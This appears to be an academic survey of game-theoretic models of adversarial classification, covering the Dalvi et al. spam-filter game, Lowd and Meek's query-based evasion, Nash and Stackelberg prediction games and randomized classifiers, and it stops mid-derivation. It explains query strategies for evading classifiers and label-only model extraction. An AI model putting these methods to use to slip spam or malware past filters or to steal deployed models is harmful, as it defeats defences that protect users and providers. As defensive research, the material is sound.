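# Stackelberg and Nash models of adversarial learning after "Adversarial Classification" (2004)

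## 2004 and 2005: the spam-filter game and the attacker who must probe the filter

Adversarial learning is the study of machine learning in settings where somebody alters the data to make a model err. Spam filtering is the standard example. A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, and it learns from past emails which words suggest spam. Spammers respond by changing their wording, so new emails no longer resemble the training emails. Most learning theory assumes that the data a model is used on come from the same source as its training data, whatever the model does. That assumption fails here because spammers change their emails in response to the filter.

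The two players are the learner, who chooses the classifier, and the adversary, who alters the data it classifies. A player's best response is the action that serves that player best, given what the other does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing only their own action. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits first, anticipating the best response of a follower who sees the commitment. A game is one-shot if each player moves once, and zero-sum if one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. Spam filtering is not zero-sum, because the effort a spammer spends rewording an email is a loss that does not benefit the filter's owner, and a wanted email sent to the spam folder hurts the filter's owner without helping the spammer.

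*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey of adversarial machine learning, dates the field's first work to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and four co-authors at the University of Washington described spam filtering as a game of this kind.

### The game between filter and spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives each player a table of payoffs. In the paper's experiments, the learner earns 1 for every email the filter classifies correctly and loses 1 for every spam email it lets through. For every wanted email it blocks, the learner loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run. The adversary earns 20 for every spam email that gets through and incurs a transformation cost for each change it makes to an email. It can change only spam.

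The filter in the game is naive Bayes, in 2004 the usual choice for spam. It starts from the log of the odds that any email at all is spam and adds one number, the log-odds, for each word:

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | innocent) ]

Words more common in spam raise the total score, and words more common in ordinary mail lower it. Adding the scores is correct only if words occur independently within each class, which is the "naive" assumption. The filter blocks an email when its total exceeds a threshold set by the learner's payoffs. If the penalty for blocking a wanted email is 10, the email must be more than (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as ordinary mail. If the penalty is 1,000, the ratio must exceed 500.5.

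An adversary who knows all these numbers looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold. Suppose an email scores 2.0 above the threshold. Adding one word would lower the score by 1.2, and adding another would lower it by 0.9, each at a cost of 1. A third word would lower it by 2.1 at a cost of 3. The first two together also lower the score by 2.1 but cost only 2, so the adversary adds them if getting the email through is worth more than 2, and otherwise sends the email unchanged. With many words and unequal costs, this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues round the log-odds to whole steps and then solve the problem by dynamic programming, to any precision they like.

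The learner moves first, training naive Bayes on untouched emails as if no adversary existed. The adversary then plays a best response to that filter. Finally, the learner, who can work out what the adversary did, replaces the filter with one that accounts for the attack. For each incoming email, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam emails that the adversary would have turned into this one. The sum includes the email in its present form only if the adversary would have left it unchanged. This sum replaces the old probability that a spam email would look like this one, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

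This procedure does not end in a Nash equilibrium, because the second filter is a best response to the attack, but the attack is a best response to the first filter. In the toy example, the new formula gives the original, undisguised email probability zero as spam, because an adversary who could disguise it at a cost of 2 would have done so. The second filter therefore lets the undisguised email through, and an adversary who noticed could drop the disguise and avoid that cost. The outcome is not a Stackelberg equilibrium either, whichever player leads. A leading learner would choose a filter by anticipating the attack it will provoke, while this learner responds to an attack already made. A leading adversary would anticipate the second filter, but Dalvi and colleagues assume an adversary who thinks the learner suspects nothing.

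*Adversarial Classification* leaves equilibria aside because they are impractical to compute. It proves that in one special case, where changing one email into another either costs one unit or is impossible, a Nash equilibrium always exists and can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible emails. But the calculation needs the exact probability of every possible email, which neither player has. For general games, the best known algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, and a spam filter has too many possible actions for that. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n possible emails and 2^(2^n) ways to sort them into two classes, so five features already allow more than four billion filters. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, later found conditions under which a related game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and algorithms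 that reach it.

The other reason was that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which Dalvi and colleagues considered highly unrealistic for spammers. This objection is slightly at odds with their own model, whose second filter also assumes an optimising adversary, though one who optimises against the first filter.

The model's strongest assumption is complete information. Each player knows the other's costs and payoffs, and the adversary knows the trained filter down to the log-odds of each word. The model also assumes that no one has tampered with the training emails and that changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it in one. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that players in practice are unlikely to know each other's parameters, but argued that each side can usually make a rough guess. They listed incomplete information as future work.

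The main test in "Adversarial Classification" used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The adversary could add up to 20 words, at a cost of 1 each. At a false-positive penalty of 10, naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam emails before the attack and all 481 after it, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164. In the word-adding test, the new filter also blocked no legitimate emails, while naive Bayes blocked two. As in the toy case, the new filter lets through a legitimate email that looks like undisguised spam, because a spammer would have disguised it.

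The simulated attacker in these tests used the same procedure and had the same costs that the filter's design assumes. The figure of 93 is therefore what the method achieves when all the learner's assumptions about the adversary are correct. A spammer with different costs, or one who sent the emails unaltered, would have been a harder test.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for further rounds. In each round the adversary fits a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and attacks that model, and the learner then adapts again. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but play never settled, and the learner's utility alternated between two values. The adversary first adds the words that look most innocent, which makes them common in spam. The next model no longer treats them as innocent, so the adversary drops them. Once they disappear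 from spam, they look innocent again and the adversary goes back to using them. Later work on repeated play studies when such cycles end.

### An attacker who sees only labels

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the assumption that the adversary knows the filter. Real spammers must learn what they can from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. Lowd and Meek modelled the experiments with an adversary who may submit any instance, meaning any combination of feature values, and sees only the label that the classifier returns. In learning theory, this is called a membership query. The adversary starts with one blocked instance and one that passes, and has a cost function that measures how far any instance is from the email they would ideally send.

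The minimal adversarial cost of a classifier c under a cost function a is the lowest cost of any instance that gets through:

MAC(c, a) = min { a(x) : c passes x }

ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering. A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a family of cost functions if some algorithm always finds a minimal-cost instance that gets past the classifier, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the encoded length of the classifier and starting instances. If the algorithm always gets within a factor k of the minimal cost, the family is ACRE k-learnable. Despite the name, the adversary only needs to find one such instance and does not have to reconstruct the classifier.

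Some families of classifiers are hard to attack. If a filter passes exactly two emails and the adversary already has the one it likes less, the filter's labels don't help it find the other. The adversary can only try emails one after another, and the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features. Linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, are much easier to attack. They multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold.

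When features are continuous and the cost is proportional to the size of each change, the adversary needs to change only one feature, the one whose weight is largest relative to its cost. Suppose the score must fall by 6. Changing a feature with weight 3 and a cost of 2 per unit would cost 4 in total, while changing a feature with weight 2 and a cost of 1 per unit would cost 3. No mix of the two costs less than 3. The adversary therefore has to estimate the relative weights. It changes the blocked starting instance into the passed one, one feature at a time. The label must flip at some point, and a binary search from there finds a point very near the boundary. From a known distance to the boundary, the adversary measures how far each other feature has to move before the label flips; a short distance means a large weight. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision,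 and Lowd and Meek proved that the adversary can come within a factor 1 + ε of the minimal cost for any ε above zero.

Boolean features, such as whether a word is present, can only be switched on or off, so the adversary may have to change many at once, and finding out which ones matter is NP-hard. Lowd and Meek show this with a classifier whose weights are whole numbers, except for one feature with a tiny weight. That feature can tip the decision only if some subset of the other weights adds up exactly to the threshold. If the other weights are 3, 5 and 8, it can do so at a threshold of 11, because 3 + 8 = 11, but not at 12, because no subset adds up to 12. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

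The adversary can do well without knowing the filter's weights if every change costs the same, which Lowd and Meek call a uniform linear cost. The adversary starts from an instance that passes the filter and lists its differences from the ideal email. It then undoes any unnecessary difference, and replaces any two differences with a single new one whenever the result still passes. When neither step works any longer, the list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible. If a list less than half as long existed, its changes would have more than twice the average effect, and its best change could replace the two weakest on the current list, so the procedure would not have stopped. This proof depends on equal costs, since otherwise replacing two changes with one might not save anything.

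For their test, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features, while the simulated adversary had only 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most frequent in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. In each setting, the adversary made 1,000 runs, trying to disguise one spam email per run.

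| Word list and filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the lowest possible | Median queries | Most queries in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Frequent, naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Frequent, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
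| Random, naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median cost was thus 11 to 17% above the optimum, and the worst run was 50% above it, within the 100% that the theorem allows. These figures exclude runs in which the adversary found no starting point, meaning a single word in the message body whose change flipped the label. This happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer could avoid this problem by also changing the subject line or by starting from a different pair of emails.

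The query counts are harder to dismiss. Disguising one email took a median of 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, which is efficient in complexity-theory terms, but a mail provider might still notice that many. Lowd and Meek reply that they designed the algorithms to be easy to analyze, and that domain knowledge would cut the numbers considerably. The model itself, though, puts no penalty or limit on queries. It also assumes that the adversary knows the filter's features, or at least a usable subset of them, and that the filter stays the same throughout. Lowd and Meek themselves asked whether what an adversary learns today would help against a filter retrained tomorrow.

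The 2004 game assumes that the adversary and the learner have complete information about each other. The 2005 model drops the assumption that the adversary knows the classifier. The learner makes no move in this model, so what it knows about the adversary is irrelevant.

### Query counts after 2005

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features estimates the classifier's whole boundary before evading it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that this estimate is unnecessary when either the blocked or the passed instances form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This includes linear classifiers and detectors that flag everything outside a sphere. Reconstructing a general convex boundary can take exponentially many queries in the number of features, D.

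Getting past the classifier can take far fewer queries. Suppose the blocked set is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. All instances up to a given cost then form a diamond-shaped body with 2D corners, where D is the number of features. If the classifier blocks every corner, it also blocks everything inside, because the blocked set is convex. At most 2D queries therefore decide whether a given cost is enough, and a binary search over costs finds a near-minimal one. A refined version needs on the order of L + √L·D queries, where L is the number of steps in the binary search; no algorithm can do better than the order of L + D. If the cost is straight-line distance instead, the number of queries can become exponential again. Nelson and colleagues still assumed a fixed classifier and known features. *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (Xiao, Stibor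 and Eckert, 2012) extended the evasion problem to linear classifiers with more than two classes.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used Lowd and Meek's method to recover entire logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers that commercial prediction services offered. When a service returned only labels, this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when it also returned its confidence in each answer. Confidence values reduce the number of queries because each one gives an equation in the unknown weights, and d + 1 equations are enough to determine a model with d features. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, derived a minimum number of queries that an attacker needs to do about as well as one who knows the classifier. This minimum depends on the entropy of the classifier's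 decision boundary.

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented a label-only method for recovering a deep neural network's parameters in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the method can take exponentially many queries, because it has to observe each neuron switching on or off and some neurons in deeper layers rarely switch. They proposed inferring those neurons from the next layer. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, demonstrated label-only extraction from start to finish on small trained networks, with over 98% agreement between copy and original.

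Lowd and Meek assume that the adversary starts with an instance that passes the filter and can invent its own queries. Recent theory shows how much these advantages can matter. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves a lower bound for learning a linear classifier from labels on normally distributed examples. Part of the difficulty is that if one class makes up a small share p of the examples, the learner needs on the order of 1/p labels to see its first member. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) describes families of classifiers for which a learner who can compose any query needs exponentially fewer queries than one who must choose from a fixed pool.

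The learner's best defence can reverse depending on whether the adversary already knows the classifier. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses a classifier that may decline to answer a limited share of queries. If the adversary knows the boundary, the learner should decline queries near it, because the adversary wants to place an instance there. If the adversary is still searching for the boundary, this rule is the worst choice, because each refusal reveals that the boundary is close. The adversary can then reproduce the classifier up to an error rate ε with on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries, where d measures the complexity of the classifier family. If the learner declines at random, the adversary may need on the order of d/ε queries. This larger figure is a worst case over data distributions. For linear classifiers on well-behaved data, such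 as normally distributed features, labels alone allow the faster rate, so declining at random loses its advantage.

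## 2009 to 2012: learner and adversary move at the same time

Dalvi and co-authors did not use equilibria because they considered them impractical to compute. Other researchers simplified the game by making it zero-sum. They assumed that the adversary wants to harm the learner as much as possible, and looked for the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer dropped that assumption. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) point out in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that a fraudster who sends phishing emails wants to make money from stolen account details. This profit is not the exact reverse of a mail provider's success at catching spam without blocking wanted mail. A learner who prepares for the most harmful attack may give up accuracy to stop an attack that no spammer would bother to make.

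In the prediction game of Brückner and colleagues, both players move at the same time. The learner sets the filter's parameters without knowing how the emails will change, and the adversary changes the emails without seeing the filter. Brückner and colleagues chose simultaneous moves because mail providers do not publish their filters. The game still assumes complete information, and its adversary represents all senders together, including honest ones. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer separately modelled an adversary who does see the filter.

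### The two cost functions

The learner has n training emails x₁ to xₙ, with labels yᵢ = +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. It chooses a vector of weights w, and the filter blocks an email if its score w·x is positive. The adversary turns each xᵢ into an altered version x′ᵢ. These altered training emails stand in for future emails, which neither player can see yet. Each player wants to minimise its own cost:

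learner: Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓ_L(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_L · Ω_L(w)

adversary: Σᵢ dᵢ · ℓ_A(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_A · Ω_A(x, x′)

The sums are weighted losses, in which ℓ_L and ℓ_A measure how bad an email's score is for the learner and the adversary, and cᵢ and dᵢ are the importance of email i to each. The remaining terms are penalties. Ω_L grows with the size of the model's weights, and this penalty (regularisation) keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Ω_A, the transformation cost, grows with the distance between the original and altered emails. The regularisation parameters ρ_L and ρ_A set how much each penalty counts, so a large ρ_A strongly discourages the adversary from changing emails.

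In the version called Nash logistic regression, the learner's loss on an email with score z is log(1 + e^(−yz)), and the adversary's is log(1 + e^z). The learner's loss is small when the score has the correct sign, and the adversary's is small when the email gets through. The players therefore have opposite interests in a spam email but the same interest in a legitimate one, which both want delivered. The learner's penalty is half the squared length of w, and the adversary's is half the average squared distance between xᵢ and x′ᵢ.

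A Nash equilibrium here is a pair (w\*, x\*) in which the filter and the altered emails are best responses to each other. If there are several such pairs, the players cannot agree on one because they choose without communicating. The learner might play its part of one equilibrium while the adversary plays its part of another. Neither choice would then be a best response to the other, and the result could be arbitrarily bad for both players. Brückner and colleagues therefore argue that playing an equilibrium is rational only if exactly one exists.

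### The flawed proof and its replacement

Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 paper included a theorem on when the equilibrium is unique. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found a flaw in its proof. The proof concerned a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each player's incentives change when either player moves. It split the matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each part have positive real parts, and concluded that the same holds for their sum. This does not follow. For example, the matrices

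[1 4; 0 1] and [1 0; 4 1]

each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum, [2 4; 4 2], has eigenvalues 6 and −2. Positive eigenvalues would not have been enough anyway. The argument needs the matrix to be positive definite, which is a stronger property when a matrix is not symmetric.

Kanzow became a co-author of the 2012 paper, which proves a revised theorem. At least one equilibrium exists if both losses are convex and smooth, both penalties are strongly convex, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set of actions. The equilibrium is unique if three further conditions hold:

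- The two loss functions have the same curvature, meaning equal second derivatives, at every score.
- The product of ρ_L and ρ_A is large enough.
- Either both players give each email the same importance, or the cost of altering one email does not depend on changes to the others.

Together these conditions make the matrix positive definite, and a 1965 theorem by J. Ben Rosen then rules out a second equilibrium. The penalties discourage the learner from using large weights and the adversary from changing the original emails much. If the penalties are strong enough compared with the players' influence on each other, the game can have only one equilibrium.

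For Nash logistic regression, the second condition holds if

ρ_L · ρ_A ≥ n · Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ

If every email has the same weight, 1/n, for both players, the right-hand side is 1. If ρ_A is 8, for example, the learner's parameter must be at least 0.125. If the adversary is penalised less for changing emails and ρ_A is 2, the minimum rises to 0.5. A learner who expects the data to change a lot must therefore regularise more.

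Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature a crucial restriction, though the two logistic losses satisfy it. The condition on the action sets fits emails poorly, because a word is either present or absent but the model has to allow values in between. Brückner and colleagues expect this to make the filter more defensive than it should be, but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

### Computing the equilibrium

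Brückner and colleagues give two methods for finding the equilibrium. One starts from any pair of actions and adds up how much each player could lower its loss by switching to its best response while the other stays put. This total is zero only at the equilibrium. The method moves both players part of the way towards their best responses, choosing a step size that reduces the total, and then repeats the process.

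The other method, extragradient descent, avoids computing best responses. Each player takes a trial step in the direction that lowers its own cost function. The method then recalculates the directions at the trial point and uses them to move from the original point. Each step takes little computation, but the method often needs several thousand steps.

Brückner and colleagues tested the uniqueness condition by running both methods from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. When the product of the parameters met the bound, all runs reached the same filter, to within numerical accuracy. They also did so when the product was only a quarter of the required value. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The paper's text gives these violations as eightfold and sixteenfold, but the legend of its graph gives 16 and 64. The bound is sufficient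 but stricter than necessary, at least on these emails.

### Tests on four email collections

The experiments used four email collections, each sorted by date: 169,612 emails from an email provider (2007 to 2010), 128,117 from public mailing lists with added spam (1999 to 2006), 108,178 private emails and newsletters (2005 to 2010), and 75,496 from the TREC 2007 spam benchmark, which covers about three months. For the main comparisons, each filter trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest part of a collection. Each filter's score was its F-measure, which ranges from 0 to 1 (perfect) and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked emails that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks).

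In one test, Brückner and colleagues simulated an adversary who either left the emails unchanged or made the equilibrium changes, which they computed from a separate sample. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

| Collection | Logistic regression, no attack | Nash version, no attack | Logistic regression, attack | Nash version, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
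| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's emails, the Nash filter scored 0.033 lower without an attack and 0.013 higher with one. Its average score would therefore be higher only if the attack were present more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing lists, the break-even point is about 14%. The test favours the Nash filter, because the adversary's behaviour is exactly what that filter was designed for. Brückner and colleagues used a simulated adversary because they could not be certain that real spammers play an equilibrium.

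The simulated attack did resemble real behaviour in one respect, because the adversary mostly changed spam. On the provider's emails, it added an average of 22.5 words to each spam email and removed 31.2, but added only 0.7 to each legitimate email and removed 1.0. The model would have allowed it to change both kinds equally, but legitimate emails mostly get through already, so changing them brings little benefit.

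Real email from later dates is a harder test because the spammers are real too. Brückner and colleagues divided the later part of each collection into 20 periods and compared the filters on each, counting only statistically significant differences. Nash logistic regression beat an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that leaves a wide margin between the classes, 57 times and lost 8 times. A Nash version of the SVM beat the ordinary one 65 times and lost twice. The 80 comparisons behind each result are not independent, because the same filters were tested on all 20 periods of a collection.

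The comparison also included Invar-SVM, a zero-sum method trained against the worst possible removal of up to 25 words per spam email. It beat the ordinary SVM 20 times and lost to it 30 times, which supports the view that worst-case filters are too pessimistic for spam. On TREC 2007, the Nash filters had little advantage over the ordinary ones. Brückner and colleagues attribute this to the short period the dataset covers, during which the emails hardly changed.

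The Nash filters' advantage was greatest with few training emails and shrank as the number grew towards 3,200. Training with the best-response method took up to 150 times as long as training an ordinary filter. The method may therefore be least useful to a large provider with plenty of labelled mail.

### The adversary's parameter

The learner needs a value for ρ_A to compute the equilibrium, but a spammer has no reason to reveal it. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from past emails. They trained filters on samples from the oldest 2,000 emails and tuned both parameters on samples from the next 2,000. They hoped that spam had changed enough between the two batches to show how freely spammers alter it.

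This worked for the learner's own parameter but not for the adversary's, ρ_A. The values Brückner and colleagues chose for the learner's parameter were close to the best ones for later emails in all four collections. Changing ρ_A had almost no effect on the F-measure on the held-out emails, while the parameters mattered much more on the later test emails. They concluded that ρ_A is difficult to estimate without labelled emails from the period when the model is used or other knowledge of the adversary. They fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM, values that generally did best on the held-out emails.

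This finding undermines the equilibrium's assumption of complete information. A learner with the wrong ρ_A computes the equilibrium of a different game, and even if that equilibrium is unique, the real game's may not be. The learner also cannot tell how large its own parameter must be for uniqueness, because the minimum depends on ρ_A. The results on later email show that a rough guess can still produce a better filter, but not that spammers have the assumed costs or play the computed equilibrium. Later Bayesian games give the learner a probability distribution over the adversary's costs instead of a single value.

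### When the players may randomise

In the prediction game, each player chooses a single action, called a pure strategy. A player with a mixed strategy instead chooses probabilities and uses them to draw an action at random. If the learner chooses its filter this way, the adversary does not know exactly which filter it faces and may have to change more of an email to get it through.

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) let both players choose normal distributions. The learner sets a mean and a spread for every weight of an SVM, the adversary does the same for every feature of the altered data, and each minimises its expected cost. At least one equilibrium exists, but Rota Bulò and colleagues did not require it to be unique. Guaranteeing uniqueness could mean raising ρ_L, which stops the filter from fitting closely around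 legitimate mail, or ρ_A, which weakens the simulated attack, and either change could make the filter less secure. Brückner and colleagues' worry that the players might choose different equilibria also matters less if real attackers don't play an equilibrium.

Rota Bulò and colleagues tested this case on TREC 2007 emails, with an adversary who knew the filter perfectly and could change a growing number of words. They measured how much spam each filter caught while blocking 1% of legitimate mail. Only the randomised SVM and Invar-SVM, and not the Nash SVM, were more robust than the ordinary SVM. These two filters spread their weights more evenly over the words, so the adversary had to change more words to evade them. Both methods were also more robust on malicious PDF files, but they caught slightly less malware when there was no attack.

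The relative ranking of Invar-SVM and the Nash SVM reversed between the 2012 and 2016 tests. The choice of adversary probably explains much of this, since Invar-SVM is designed for worst-case attacks and Rota Bulò and colleagues also tuned every method against simulated attacks of increasing strength. They did not determine how much of the randomised SVM's robustness comes from randomising.

In other games, randomising is unavoidable. If a filter always blocks attacks above a fixed level, the adversary stays just below it, and the learner then gains by lowering the level. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, worked out the equilibria of such a game. The learner faces an adversary with probability p, and otherwise a normal user whose behaviour follows a known distribution. An attack v earns the adversary R(v) even if the learner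 detects it, but the adversary loses c_d if detected. The learner's payoff is the negative of the adversary's, minus c_fa for each false alarm.

The learner may use any classifier, but Dritsoula and colleagues proved that it loses nothing by using only thresholds on the adversary's reward. With 10 possible attacks, this leaves at most 11 classifiers to consider out of 1,024. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the possible rewards in increasing order, and P(rᵢ) the probability that a normal user's behaviour would have reward rᵢ. Apart from special cases at the ends of the range the players use, the equilibrium probabilities are:

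threshold at rᵢ: (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d

attack with reward rᵢ: ((1 − p) / p) · (c_fa / c_d) · P(rᵢ)

The first formula makes the expected cost of detection rise as fast as the reward, so the adversary gains nothing by being greedier or more cautious within the range. The second balances the learner's gain from catching attacks against its cost from false alarms. The adversary therefore imitates normal behaviour, but only among the attacks with the highest rewards. In one example, an attacker can access a server up to 100 times and earns 1 each time. Detection costs the attacker 120, a false alarm costs the learner 140, and one user in five is an attacker. The learner chooses each threshold inside the range with probability 1/120, and the attacker chooses each number of accesses in that range about 4.7 times as often as a normal user does.

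This game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, although it is not zero-sum itself. The penalty for false alarms depends only on the classifier, so adding it to the adversary's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the adversary's best response. Linear programming can then find an equilibrium efficiently, and the learner's equilibrium strategy gives it the best guarantee against any adversary. Worst-case planning is therefore not too pessimistic merely because the players' aims are not exactly opposed, although Brückner and colleagues' argument might suggest that it is.

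The result depends on special assumptions, though. The adversary keeps its reward when caught, and the penalty for detection is the same for every attack and equals the learner's gain. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption fails for spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it. That assumption suits malicious apps or fake news better, because these can do harm before anyone removes them.

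Later work found mixed equilibria in other classification games. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier et al., 2021) studies a zero-sum game in which the adversary makes small changes to inputs to cause errors. If both players may randomise, the lowest risk the learner can guarantee equals the highest risk the adversary can impose without seeing the classifier. An exact equilibrium exists if some randomised classifier achieves that lowest risk. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the existence result to a slightly different formulation and to a regularised version.

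In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021), attacking and defending both have costs, and an equilibrium in which both players randomise exists only for certain costs. When this equilibrium exists, it is unique. Nash's theorem guarantees that a game with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium in which players may randomise. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) applies this theorem to a defender who chooses how to monitor a network. In one example, the defender uses each of two complete configurations half the time, while the attacker does not randomise.

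Randomizing the classifier hides information from the adversary only if the draw stays secret. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who change their own data to get a favourable decision, and distinguishes models by whether these people see the drawn classifier before they respond. If they do, they can respond to it as they would to any fixed classifier. A spam filter that a provider draws once and then uses for months is little more secret than a classifier shown to the adversary, because the adversary can probe it with queries, as Lowd and Meek described.

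## 2011 onwards: the learner commits first and the adversary responds

A spammer who can test emails against a filter before sending them moves after the mail provider. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) therefore warned against relying on the Nash equilibrium of their own 2009 game. Playing it guarantees the learner a good result only if the adversary also plays its part of the equilibrium, the game has only one equilibrium, and the adversary has no information about the filter when altering the emails. The last condition fails when the spammer can test emails against the filter.

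They proposed a Stackelberg game instead, in which the learner leads and the adversary responds to the filter it sees. The learner still has to know the adversary's costs and assume that the adversary minimises them, but the adversary no longer has to work out an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the learner can use any of its optimal filters, because they all give it the same cost.

This game assumes that the adversary knows the whole filter. Brückner and Scheffer, writing with Kanzow in 2012, called this assumption usually pessimistic because providers keep their filters secret.

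### How much the adversary can find out

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, gave a reason to expect well-informed adversaries. If the learner has an algorithm that efficiently finds a good filter from labelled emails, an adversary can collect emails together with the filter's decisions and run the same algorithm on them. The adversary's task is slightly easier than the learner's, because at least one filter of the right kind, the learner's own, fits the adversary's data perfectly. With enough emails, the copy can agree with the original on as large a share of mail as the adversary likes. In tests on emails from Enron, copying worked better for SVMs than for naive Bayes. Vorobeychik and Li attributed this to the SVM being the more effective learning algorithm, which helps the adversary as much as the learner.

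They present this result as a generalisation of ACRE learning, but a copy that is right about most emails does not necessarily show a way past the filter. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that passes only two emails. If both are rare, a copy that blocks everything almost always agrees with the filter but is useless to a spammer.

The learner can make copying harder by training two filters and drawing one at random for each email. If the filters disagree on a share Δ of emails, and the learner uses one of them with probability p, the adversary's best copy is wrong on a share

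Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

Randomising between accurate filters hides little from an adversary because the filters are so similar. Two filters that each misclassify 2% of emails can disagree on at most 4%, so the adversary's copy is wrong at most 2% of the time.

Whether the learner should randomise between the two filters depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the adversary crafts one instance to get past one of the filters. The attack always succeeds if the learner draws that filter, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if it draws the other, where Δ is the share of emails on which the filters disagree. Against this attack, the learner should use each filter half the time, even if one is more accurate, because otherwise the adversary gains by attacking the filter used more often. The attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is 98% when Δ is 4%.

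Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of instances, the learner should usually use the more accurate filter. Vorobeychik and Li consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and spear phishing, which aims at particular people, closer to a targeted one. Leaving randomisation out of the game, so that the learner commits to a single filter, therefore matters little for ordinary spam.

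Randomising can help more when the learner varies a detector's sensitivity. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý et al. (2014) analysed Nash and Stackelberg equilibria for network intrusion detection. They found that choosing randomly among several sensitivity settings forces a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected cost.

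### One equation per email

Both players have the same kind of costs as in the simultaneous game, with the penalties used in Nash logistic regression. The learner now chooses w to minimise its own cost, given that the adversary will respond with the altered emails x′ᵢ that minimise the adversary's cost for that w. This is bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another as a constraint. To evaluate a single candidate filter, the learner has to solve the adversary's problem for that filter. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all costs and constraints are linear.

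The main difficulty comes from limits on which emails the adversary may produce. For example, if a feature cannot fall below zero, the adversary's response changes smoothly with the weights until the feature reaches zero, then suddenly stops changing. The learner's objective can have a kink at that point, so an algorithm has no derivative to follow there.

Brückner and Scheffer's theorem removes these limits by letting features take any value. It also requires the adversary's loss to be convex and smooth. The adversary then has exactly one best response to each filter:

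x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢ · w

τᵢ = −(n · dᵢ / ρ_A) · ℓ′_A(w·xᵢ + τᵢ · ‖w‖², yᵢ)

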